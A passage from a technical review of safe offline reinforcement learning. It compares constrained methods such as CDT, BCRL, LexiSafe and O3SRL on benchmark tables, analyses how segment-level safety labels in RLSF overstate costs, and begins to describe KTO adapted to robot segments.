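COptiDICE estimates a weight for each recorded state and action, equal to how often the best safe policy would visit it divided by how often it appears in the data. If braking at the line makes up 1% of the recorded steps and would make up 3% of the safe policy's steps, its weight is 3. The method aims for weights that give the data the highest possible return at a cost within budget. It then trains the policy to imitate the weighted data, so the policy depends on those weights being accurate.

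The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next recorded action from the recent steps, the return still to come and the cost still to come. To use the trained model, the user sets a target return and a cost budget, and the program subtracts each reward and cost from them as it occurs. One model can therefore serve many budgets. But if the user asks for 400 points at zero cost and no recorded driver managed that, training doesn't determine whether the policy will fall short of the return or exceed the budget.

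### The DSRL scores

Each entry below gives normalised reward / normalised cost, averaged over three budgets. The last column gives the number of tasks with an average cost of at most 1, counted from Gong and colleagues' results for individual tasks.

| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 of 38 |
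| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 of 38 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 of 38 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 of 38 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 of 38 |

When safe offline methods fail, they usually exceed the cost budget rather than earn too little return. Even with the true cost of every step, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE did little better at staying within budget than behavior cloning on the whole dataset.

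CPQ was over-cautious in MetaDrive. It incurred almost no cost, but its reward was negative on all nine tasks, while plain behavior cloning on the same data averaged 0.42. BEAR-Lag was almost as cautious there. Yet CPQ isn't cautious in general, since its cost on CarButton2, a SafetyGym task, was 12.5 times the budget. Its cost estimates are probably too high on some datasets, which makes the policy over-cautious, and too low on others, which makes it unsafe.

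### Why the averages mislead

CDT's average reward was only 0.29 on the seven MetaDrive tasks where it stayed within budget. Its average over all nine tasks (0.42 reward / 0.80 cost) makes it look like the best safe method, but 46% of that reward came from two tasks where its policies were unsafe: 0.87 / 1.10 on the medium road with sparse traffic and 0.88 / 2.41 on the same road with dense traffic.

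BC-Safe's average cost of 0.58 in MetaDrive is misleading for the opposite reason. One task, the hard road with sparse traffic, has a cost of 3.25, more than three times the budget. The other eight average 0.24, about a quarter of the budget.

An average can also hide both kinds of failure. CPQ's SafetyGym average of 0.27 / 2.79 includes 0.37 / 12.51 on CarButton2 and −1.01 / 0.00 on the ant velocity task. On the ant task, its return was lower than that of the worst recorded trajectory by more than the full range of recorded returns.

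Averaging only over the tasks where a method was safe doesn't fully solve this, because each method is safe on a different set of tasks. CDT stayed within budget on nine of the 21 SafetyGym tasks and averaged 0.60 on those, compared with 0.54 overall. Five of the nine are velocity tasks, where high rewards are common. Counting the safe tasks and then comparing rewards task by task is better.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

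These comparisons don't yet show how much return a policy could have earned safely. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) provides a better reference point with BCRL, a method that learns about cost and reward separately.

BCRL first estimates Q\*_C(s,a), the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. It adds the remaining budget δ to the state and permits an action only if Q\*_C(s,a) ≤ δ. An ordinary offline algorithm then maximises reward among the permitted actions. Because the cost estimates don't depend on the policy being trained, BCRL has no multiplier to adjust.

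Subtracting each cost from δ as it occurs is enough when every action has a certain outcome, but not when luck is involved. Suppose δ is 5, and pulling out has a one-in-five chance of leading to a scrape that will cost 10 whatever the car does next. The expected cost is 2, so BCRL permits it. If the car is unlucky, though, the remaining 5 can't cover the 10, and no permitted action is left. BCRL therefore updates the budget differently (leaving out the discount factor):

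$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\left[\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)\right]$$

V\*_C(s′) is the lowest achievable future cost from the next state. The margin in brackets is 5 − 2 = 3, so the new budget is 10 + 3 = 13 after bad luck and 0 + 3 = 3 after good luck. The average is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5, which equals the original budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within budget if the cost values are exact. In random environments, it may be stricter than necessary and exclude some policies that would also have stayed within budget. In a small grid world where they could compute the best safe policy, the resulting loss of return was small and vanished as the randomness decreased.

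BCRL scored 0.38 / 0.57 in SafetyGym, 0.58 / 0.67 in BulletGym and 0.69 / 0.81 in MetaDrive, and its average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar followed the standard DSRL procedure, and their CDT averages are identical to those in the table above, so the two sets of results should be comparable.

Compared with BCRL, BC-Safe looks less cautious than its reputation suggests, except in MetaDrive. It earned only 0.04 less than BCRL in SafetyGym and 0.06 less in BulletGym, but 0.51 less in MetaDrive. On the easy road with medium traffic, BC-Safe scored 0.04 / 0.29 and BCRL 0.73 / 0.94, so a policy could evidently earn far more there without exceeding the budget on average. BCRL's return isn't an upper limit, so BC-Safe may have fallen further short of the achievable return in SafetyGym and BulletGym than these gaps suggest.

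Newer methods can be over-cautious too. In the same tests, CCAC, a 2025 method that takes the cost budget as an input, scored −0.06 / 0.07 in MetaDrive, nearly identical to CPQ. It scored 0.41 / 3.18 in SafetyGym, so it also shares CPQ's other failure.

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL on ship navigation, using about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. The learned policy steers one ship through congested traffic while the other ships follow their recorded routes and don't react to it. The ship earns 100 points for reaching its destination and incurs a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel.

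| Who steers | Close-encounter rate | Trips completed | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 0.30 | 100% | 4.4 |
| BCRL | 0.26 | 88% | 3.7 |
| CAPS | 0.23 | 73% | 5.7 |
| LSPC | 0.17 | 23% | 8.5 |
| CCAC | 0.11 | 0% | 21.4 |

CAPS switches between several pre-trained policies according to the budget, and LSPC trains separate models for safety and reward. Methods with fewer close encounters also completed fewer trips. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters but never arrived, and its ship was hardly cautious, travelling almost five times as fast as the captains did. A policy can have low cost and low return because it has gone somewhere useless, and the two scores alone can't distinguish this from excessive caution.

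### Safety first, then reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks safety above reward instead of weighting one against the other. Each round of training first shifts the policy towards recorded actions with lower future cost than usual for that state, then shifts the same network towards actions with higher return. The second update could undo the first, so it includes a cost penalty with a multiplier that rises when the estimated cost exceeds the budget. This penalty makes LexiSafe closer to the Lagrangian methods than a strict ranking would suggest.

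LexiSafe averaged 0.79 / 0.65 on five SafetyGym velocity tasks and 0.61 / 0.50 on seven BulletGym tasks (all except DroneRun), and it stayed within budget on all twelve. Yang and colleagues don't state their budgets, but their BC-Safe scores are identical to Gong and colleagues' on every task, which suggests that at least the baseline scores use the standard budgets.

LexiSafe's 0.79 isn't comparable with BCRL's 0.38 for SafetyGym, because LexiSafe's figure covers five velocity tasks and BCRL's covers all 21 tasks. BC-Safe scores 0.34 on the full set and 0.70 on these five. Most of LexiSafe's advantage over BC-Safe comes from one robot, the hopper, where LexiSafe scored 0.70 and BC-Safe 0.36. On the other four velocity tasks, LexiSafe averages 0.81 and BC-Safe 0.79. Yang and colleagues also left out CDT, which scores 0.81 / 0.41 on the same five tasks in Gong and colleagues' results. If the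 budgets match, LexiSafe has no lead over CDT on these tasks.

The BulletGym results are more favourable. BC-Safe averages 0.55 / 0.83 on the same seven tasks and goes over budget on two of them, while LexiSafe earns more and exceeds none. (Yang and colleagues print average costs of 0.14 and 0.94 for BC-Safe on the two sets of tasks, but its individual scores average 0.52 and 0.83.)

Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment on choosing the penalty for a crash. On an easy MetaDrive road with dense traffic, they subtracted weighted crash and speeding costs from the reward, trying crash weights up to 5,000. None of the weights gave a satisfactory policy. A version of LexiSafe that dealt with crashes first, then speeding, then reward met both cost limits and still earned a high reward.

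### Choosing the penalty during training

Chemingui and colleagues keep the Lagrangian penalty but drop the separate procedure for estimating the policy's cost. Their method, O3SRL, has a short list of possible values for λ, usually five between 0 and 5. Every ten training steps, a bandit algorithm (a rule for choosing repeatedly among options based on their past results) picks one of them. An offline algorithm then trains for a few steps on the combined reward

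$$r'=r-\lambda\left[c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\right]$$

where γ is the discount factor and (1 − γ)κ is roughly one step's share of the budget. The bandit favours whichever λ makes the current policy's value lowest. That is a large λ if the policy is over budget and a small one if it is under.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure comes close to the best trade-off between reward and cost. The proof concerns an average over the policies from all rounds, but the experiments use only the last policy, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

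To show why λ should change during training, they also trained policies with λ fixed. These are the results for DroneCircle, as reward / cost:

| Budget | No penalty | Second | Third | Fourth | Strongest penalty | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 / 18.18 | 0.86 / 16.52 | 0.55 / 2.47 | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.90 / 4.54 | 0.87 / 4.33 | 0.75 / 2.80 | 0.49 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.36 |
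| 40 | 0.90 / 2.27 | 0.87 / 2.21 | 0.82 / 1.88 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

None of the fixed penalties uses the budget of 40 well. The third leads to almost twice the permitted cost, while the fourth leads to only 8% of it but lowers the reward from 0.82 to 0.52. Any safe policy chosen from this list would therefore be over-cautious. O3SRL reached a reward of 0.65 by mixing penalties during training.

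O3SRL's results still depend on the list of penalties. When Chemingui and colleagues spaced the five values evenly instead of packing more of them near zero, its reward at a budget of 40 fell from 0.65 to 0.45. At a budget of 5, limiting the penalty λ to 2 led to 13 times the permitted cost, while allowing values up to 10 reduced the reward from 0.49 to 0.37. They measured these effects by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only recordings couldn't do.

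### What strict budgets do to the scores

The main O3SRL test used a cost budget of 5 on the eight BulletGym tasks, where the standard budgets are 10, 20 and 40. O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay within budget on all eight, with an average normalized reward of 0.51 and an average normalized cost of 0.16. On DroneRun, however, CDT also stayed within budget and did better on both measures, with a reward of 0.58 and a cost of 0.07, compared with 0.32 and 0.68 for O3SRL.

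Most of the older baselines were much less safe at this budget. Averaged over the eight tasks, BC-Safe went from 0.52 / 0.82 under the standard budgets to 0.46 / 2.03, and CDT went from 0.68 / 1.04 to 0.61 / 2.07. BC-Safe stayed within budget on one task and CDT on two. A stricter filter leaves BC-Safe with fewer trajectories to copy, and the same copying error takes up a larger share of the budget. An extra cost of 3 per trajectory is 60% of a budget of 5 but 7.5% of a budget of 40.

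Part of the change comes from dividing the cost by a smaller budget. COptiDICE scored 0.55 / 2.55 under the standard budgets of 10, 20 and 40, and 0.55 / 8.80 under a budget of 5. A policy with a fixed total cost of 44 would have normalised costs of 4.4, 2.2 and 1.1 at the standard budgets, which average 2.57, and 8.80 at a budget of 5. COptiDICE apparently behaved much the same whatever the budget was. So O3SRL's 0.16 and BCRL's 0.67 in BulletGym can't be used to judge which method is safer or more cautious, because they refer to different budgets.

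For methods that do respond to the budget, a stricter one costs return. O3SRL's rewards on four BulletGym tasks were:

| Budget | BallRun | DroneRun | BallCircle | DroneCircle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Cutting the cost budget from 40 to 5 lowers the average reward by about 28%, but the loss is uneven. In BallRun, the reward halves between budgets of 40 and 20 and then barely falls further. At a budget of 20, the policy incurs only 6% of the allowed cost, so it may be over-cautious there, though these results don't show whether a better policy exists.

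A strict budget isn't necessarily the cause of a low reward. On BallCircle with a budget of 5, FISOR, which aims for no violations at all, scored a reward of 0.32 and a normalized cost of 0.00. O3SRL scored 0.62 and 0.06 from the same data, almost twice the reward for about 0.3 more cost per trajectory.

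## How can a safety label on a whole segment make harmless behaviour look unsafe?

The methods in the previous section used the cost of every step. A binary label that marks a whole segment unsafe shows only that something in it was unsafe, so the learner has to infer which steps were responsible. If it also counts ordinary driving as unsafe, the policy can become over-cautious even though every label was correct.

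Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, analyse this problem for their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The learner knows the reward and the cost budget but not the cost. Each combination of state and action is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. (For brevity, "state" below means such a combination.)

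### One unsafe state makes the segment unsafe

The labeller watches a whole trajectory, then marks each segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to apply it more consistently than a rule based on the number of unsafe states or on a general impression.

Let p(s,a) be the learner's estimate of the probability that a state is safe. A segment σ is safe only if all its states are, so its estimated probability of being safe is a product:

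$$p(\sigma)=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$$

Four states at 0.9 each give 0.66. The obvious way to train the estimates is to make the actual labels as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{safe }\sigma}\log p(\sigma)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe }\sigma}\log\left[1-p(\sigma)\right]$$

This loss works poorly on long segments. If every estimate is 0.9, the product over 500 steps is about 10⁻²³. The learner then already predicts an unsafe label with near certainty, so receiving one barely changes any estimate, including that of the state where the crash happened. If the product is almost 1 and the label is unsafe, the correction is very large. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss with one label per trajectory, the gradients (which determine how training adjusts the network) quickly vanished or exploded.

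### Copying the label to every state

RLSF therefore replaces 1 − ∏p in the second term with ∏(1 − p), which gives the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}}=-\sum_{\text{safe }\sigma}\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe }\sigma}\sum_t\log\left[1-p(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The surrogate loss replaces the probability that *at least one* state is unsafe with the probability that *every* state is unsafe. If two states each have a 0.9 probability of being safe, this changes the value from 0.19 to 0.01. The replacement is never larger than the original probability, so the surrogate loss is an upper bound on the original loss.

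RLSF copies a segment's label to every state in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the states. If one step in a 50-step segment involves a scrape, all 50 states get an unsafe label. Chirra and colleagues treat this as classification with noisy labels and rely on harmless states also appearing in enough safe segments.

The surrogate loss is lowest when

$$p_*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

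where d_g and d_b are how often the state occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF gives the state a cost of 1 if p\* is below one half, that is, if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Suppose 100 recorded segments show a car crossing the junction and driving off on the far side, and 60 of them include a scrape during the crossing. Driving off comes after the scrape, so it can't have caused it. But the p\* of driving off is 40/100 = 0.4, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1. If waiting at the line occurs only in safe segments, its p\* is 1 and its cost is 0. A policy with a strict budget will then keep the car on the near side of the junction.

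### Why the error only overstates cost

RLSF can't make the opposite mistake if its assumptions hold. An unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment, so its d_g is 0, its p\* is 0 and its inferred cost is 1, as it should be. Only safe states can end up in the wrong class. Chirra and colleagues' Proposition 3 puts this as a formula (leaving out the discount factor):

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C_*]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\text{number of visits to safe states with } d_b>d_g\right]$$

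C\* is the inferred cost of a trajectory and C is its true cost. The right-hand side can't be negative. If a policy has a true cost of 5 and spends 30 steps per trajectory in misclassified safe states, its inferred cost is 35.

It follows directly that any policy whose inferred cost is within budget also has a true cost within budget (Corollary 1). The reverse doesn't hold, since the policy in the example is safe under a budget of 20 but looks unsafe because its inferred cost is 35. If it was the best safe policy available, the learner has to use one with a lower return.

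The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state. If a state occurs in no labelled segment, d_g and d_b are both 0 and p\* is undefined. A neural network will still output a number for that state and may wrongly class the state as safe. This assumption is especially hard to meet in offline learning, because distributional shift leads to new situations that nobody can label afterwards.

The guarantee also requires correct labels and a classifier that reaches the optimum. Even if labellers overlook a few scrapes, though, an unsafe state keeps its cost of 1 as long as most of the segments containing it are labelled unsafe.

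The threshold of one half is stricter than the guarantee requires. With perfect labels, every state in a segment labelled safe is safe, so the learner could give a cost only to states that never occur in a safe segment. Corollary 1 would still hold, and far fewer safe states would be misclassified. This would be risky with human labels, because if a labeller overlooked one scrape, every state in that segment would look safe.

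### How long is too long?

The number of safe states RLSF misclassifies depends on segment length. If each other state in a safe state's segment is independently unsafe with probability 1%, then in a segment of L steps the other L − 1 states are all safe with probability 0.99^(L−1). This probability is 50.5% for 69 steps and 49.98% for 70. So once segments reach 70 steps, the safe state appears mostly in unsafe segments, and RLSF classifies it as unsafe.

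The same is true of every other safe state, so RLSF would give every state a cost of 1. A 1,000-step trajectory would have an inferred cost of 1,000, although the recorded behaviour has a true cost of about 10. Corollary 1 would remain true, but no policy would satisfy its condition.

The critical length falls to 15 steps if 5% of states are unsafe and rises to 694 if 0.1% are. Real unsafe steps tend to come in runs, because a car that has left the road usually stays off it for a while. If the same 1% of unsafe steps came in runs of about ten, the critical length would be nearly 700 steps instead of 70. Even with this clustering, safe states that usually come just before or after an incident, such as driving off in the example above, can still look unsafe.

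### A proportional limit instead

Gong and colleagues' computed labels use a proportional rule. With a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps, a 64-step segment is allowed a cost of up to 20 × 64/1,000 = 1.28. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the segment may contain one unsafe step but not two.

The table shows the chance that a safe state lies in a safe segment under each rule, again assuming that each of the other states is unsafe with probability 1%.

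| Steps in segment | No unsafe step allowed | Unsafe steps allowed by the proportional rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 91% |
| 64 | 53% | 1 | 87% |
| 70 | 50% | 1 | 85% |
| 200 | 14% | 4 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10 | 99% |

For segments shorter than 50 steps, the segment's share of the budget is less than 1, so the two rules are identical. On long segments they differ sharply, and the proportional rule does well because the behaviour in this example has an average cost of 10, well within the budget of 20. If the average were 30, most long segments would be unsafe under either rule.

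The proportional rule can still make acceptable behaviour look unsafe. Gong and colleagues note that a policy that meets the limit on every segment also meets the budget for the trajectory, since the shares add up to the whole. But a trajectory can be within budget without meeting every segment limit. For example, a trajectory with a total cost of 10, all in one 64-step segment, uses half its budget, but that segment has almost eight times its permitted cost. A learner that avoids every unsafe segment will avoid this trajectory.

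Whole-number costs tighten the limit further. A 1,000-step trajectory divides into fifteen 64-step segments, which can each have at most one unsafe step, and a 40-step remainder, which can have none. To pass on every segment, the trajectory can have a total cost of at most 15, not 20.

RLSF's guarantee doesn't hold for proportional labels, because a safe segment can contain unsafe steps. Suppose brushing the kerb has a cost of 1, and the recorded drivers did it at most once per segment and did nothing else unsafe. Every segment is then safe, so copying labels to states would give kerb-brushing a cost of 0, and a new policy could do it at every step. Copying labels can therefore make unsafe behaviour look harmless as well as make harmless behaviour look unsafe. Gong and colleagues' own method doesn't estimate a cost for each state, and on one drone task its policies had lower costs as the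 segments got longer.

### What happened in RLSF's experiments

RLSF trains online. It repeatedly runs its current policy in the simulator, collects labels for some of the new trajectories, retrains the cost classifier and updates the policy. The policy update uses PPO-Lagrangian, an online algorithm with an adjustable cost penalty. To reduce labelling, RLSF collects labels only for trajectories with enough states unlike those already labelled.

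Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three highway scenarios, with a script computing the labels from the true costs. The table compares RLSF's average over six runs with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true costs, so it somewhat overstates how far RLSF falls behind. Percentages after the slash are the share of unsafe steps, on tasks with a cost budget of 0. The other figures there are total costs, with budgets of 40 for the Goal tasks and 35 for the Push tasks.

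| Task | Steps per label | Trajectories labelled | True costs | RLSF | Share of return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 45.3 / 0.40% | 36.4 / 1.90% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 / 0.84% | 9.4 / 0.54% | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 | 647 | 22.6 / 3.91% | 16.1 / 0.01% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2,787 / 0.42% | 2,113 / 0.06% | 76% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1,705 / 0.19% | 1,409 / 0.29% | 83% |
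| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 / 0.16% | 2,783 / 0.05% | 94% |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 | 94% |
| Car Goal | 1 | 3,867 | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 | 89% |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 | 45% |
| Car Push | 1 | 3,368 | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 | 50% |

A single label for 500 or 1,000 steps worked surprisingly well, given the calculation above. Online training is probably part of the reason. As the policy gets safer, it produces more trajectories without any unsafe state, and the classifier can learn from these which states are harmless. The mix of safe and unsafe segments in a fixed set of recordings doesn't change.

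The last four tasks needed a label for every state, which can mean a thousand labels per trajectory. Chirra and colleagues labelled each state because the robots touch small obstacles only briefly, and one label for a long segment gives little indication of where the contact was. When they tried longer segments on Point Goal, RLSF overestimated costs far more than on Point Circle, and its performance dropped. The highway scenarios also needed a label for every state, because an untrained driving policy would have made every long segment unsafe, leaving no safe segments for the classifier to compare them with.

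Segment labels can't explain all the lost return. The two Push tasks lost the most, even though they had one label per state, so neighbouring states could not have confused the classifier. The safety guarantee also did not always hold in practice. On Point Circle, 1.9% of the 500 steps in each trajectory were unsafe, which is 9.5 steps against a budget of 0.

Chirra and colleagues isolated the inferred costs better in another test. They took the costs learned with a simple point robot, kept them fixed, and used them to train a four-legged robot on the same task. On the Circle task, the four-legged robot's return was 2.00, compared with 2.69 when trained with the true costs, and 0.18% of its steps were unsafe, compared with 0.63%. We would expect both differences if the inferred costs were overstated, though each figure averages only three runs.

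They also tried to correct the overestimate by adding a constant to the budget. On Car Circle, larger constants gave better performance. The guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance.

RLSF also became over-cautious when it kept only the labels from about the last two rounds. Chirra and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. When the classifier overestimates the cost of a region, the policy avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the error, whereas underestimates get corrected because the policy goes there. An offline learner can't correct either error this way.

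### Fitting the label without copying it

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), which also trains online, gives each step its own factor between 0 and 1 instead of copying the label to every step. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. For example, a rejected four-step trajectory can have factors of 1, 1, 0.05 and 1. Their product is 0.05, which fits the label, and only the third step is treated as unsafe. RLSF's surrogate loss would push the safety estimates down for all four steps.

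This brings back the product that RLSF had to abandon. To keep training stable, Low and colleagues add the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, and limit each logarithm to a minimum of −7. Their network also has a memory of earlier steps, so the same action can get a different factor depending on what came before.

They compared TraCeS with RLSF and with PPO-Lagrangian using the true costs, at a budget of 25. Each entry gives return / total cost.

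| Task | True costs | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
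| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

On five of the eight tasks, RLSF used less than a quarter of its budget, which is consistent with overstated costs. On the ant task, it also earned a third less reward than the method with true costs. But on Walker2d it earned the most reward of the three methods with almost no cost, so an unused budget doesn't always mean a method was too cautious. On CarCircle1, RLSF went over budget, and its costs varied widely between runs. TraCeS stayed within budget on all eight tasks and earned more reward than RLSF on six.

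A related offline method uses *stop-feedback*, a single signal at the first unsafe step. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread the cost of that signal over the steps of the trajectory while keeping its total the same, and prove that this leaves the set of safe policies unchanged. Copying a segment's label to every step has no such guarantee, since it can turn one unsafe step in a 64-step segment into a cost of 64. In highway driving and robotic manipulation tests, the redistribution method had substantially lower violation rates than methods that used the sparse signal directly or trained a classifier, though this doesn't rule out over-caution.

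### What theory predicts about segment length

Long segments have another disadvantage when labels are binary. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast an agent can learn a reward function from one signal per segment. Its theory covers online learning, where the agent chooses a new policy for each episode, and includes no safety limit. Each episode has H steps divided into m equal segments, and each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max.

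With *binary feedback*, a segment with total reward x gets a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With *summed feedback*, the agent sees the total itself plus some noise. Du and colleagues measure regret, which here means the total return lost over all training episodes compared with the best policy. For binary feedback, their bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

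They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. The table shows its effect in their experimental setting, where H = 100 and r_max = 0.5.

| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | Highest segment reward | Chance of a thumbs up at that reward | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 12 |
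| 5 | 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 148 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | almost exactly 100% | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

Suppose one policy earns the maximum reward and another earns 10% less. With five-step segments, their totals are 2.5 and 2.25, and they get a thumbs up 92.4% and 90.5% of the time. An agent can detect that difference with enough episodes. With one segment per episode, the totals are 50 and 45, and both policies get a thumbs up practically every time, so the labels contain almost no information about which policy is better.

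Du and colleagues tested this in a small simulated problem with nine states and five actions, over 30,000 episodes. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. More segments also mean more labels per episode, but collecting the same number of labels from extra full-length episodes wouldn't make up for such a large factor.

With summed feedback, by contrast, the main term in the regret bound grows with √H and depends on m only through a logarithm. Suppose the noise in each step's reward has a variance of 1. A single sum over 100 steps then has a noise variance of 100. Ten sums over 10 steps have a variance of 10 each, and adding them to get the episode's return gives a variance of 100 again. The agent gets more numbers but learns no more about the total, which determines which policy is best.

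This qualifies Ren and Xie's finding that replacing a score with a single bit makes learning only slightly harder. The effect contained in their constants has an explicit counterpart here, which grows exponentially with segment length.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the online theory to problems with very many states, using a list of known features to describe each state and action. The exponential factor remains for binary feedback, with a matching lower bound, and the results for summed feedback still barely depend on m.

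The learner can also choose where to cut each trajectory after seeing it. Equal segments gave the best bound because long segments are much less informative. In the bound, each segment contributes 1 divided by the slope of the thumbs-up curve at that segment's highest possible reward. With a maximum reward per step of r_max = 0.5, cutting 20 steps into two segments of 10 gives a sum of about 301, while segments of 5 and 15 give about 1,824.

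RLSF's safety labels follow a fixed rule rather than this probability curve, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But long segments make them uninformative in a similar way. If each state independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 99.3% of 500-step segments are labelled unsafe.

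## Why can a single good-or-bad label produce low-return policies?

Asking people for one overall good-or-bad label per clip is simpler than asking about the task and safety separately, and a popular training method for language models already learns from such labels. When Gong and colleagues adapted that method to simulated robots and cars, many of the policies did worse at the task than the worst recorded trajectory, and some of those policies also exceeded the safety limit.

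### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The usual alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), works much like CPL and needs pairs of responses to the same prompt.

The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, notice differences less the further they are from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. KTO builds these features into its loss, which *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on language-model training, writes as two cases:

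$$\text{loss}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-S(\beta(r-z_0))\right]&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,S(\beta(r-z_0))&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here r is the log ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for response y to prompt x, and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

The reference point z₀ is the average log ratio over the model's own responses, which measures how far the model has moved from π_ref. If training makes a desirable response more probable through a crude change that affects many other responses, z₀ rises and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable response. Computing z₀ exactly is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts, and replace any negative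 estimate with zero.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of examples. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic output.

Because most public datasets contain preferences, KTO was also tested on split pairs, with every preferred response marked desirable and every rejected one undesirable. The KTO paper calls this assumption naive, but it worked well. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after 90% of the desirable examples were discarded and λ_D was raised to 13.33. So splitting pairs or having few desirable examples does not necessarily lead to poor results.

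### The loss for segments

A language model's response counts as one action, but a segment contains many. Gong and colleagues therefore add up the log ratios over the segment:

$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad u(\sigma)=\psi(\sigma)-z_{\text{ref}}$$

The reference point z_ref is now the average score ψ of the recorded segments under the current policy. With y = +1 for a good segment and −1 for a bad one, the loss is the average over all segments of

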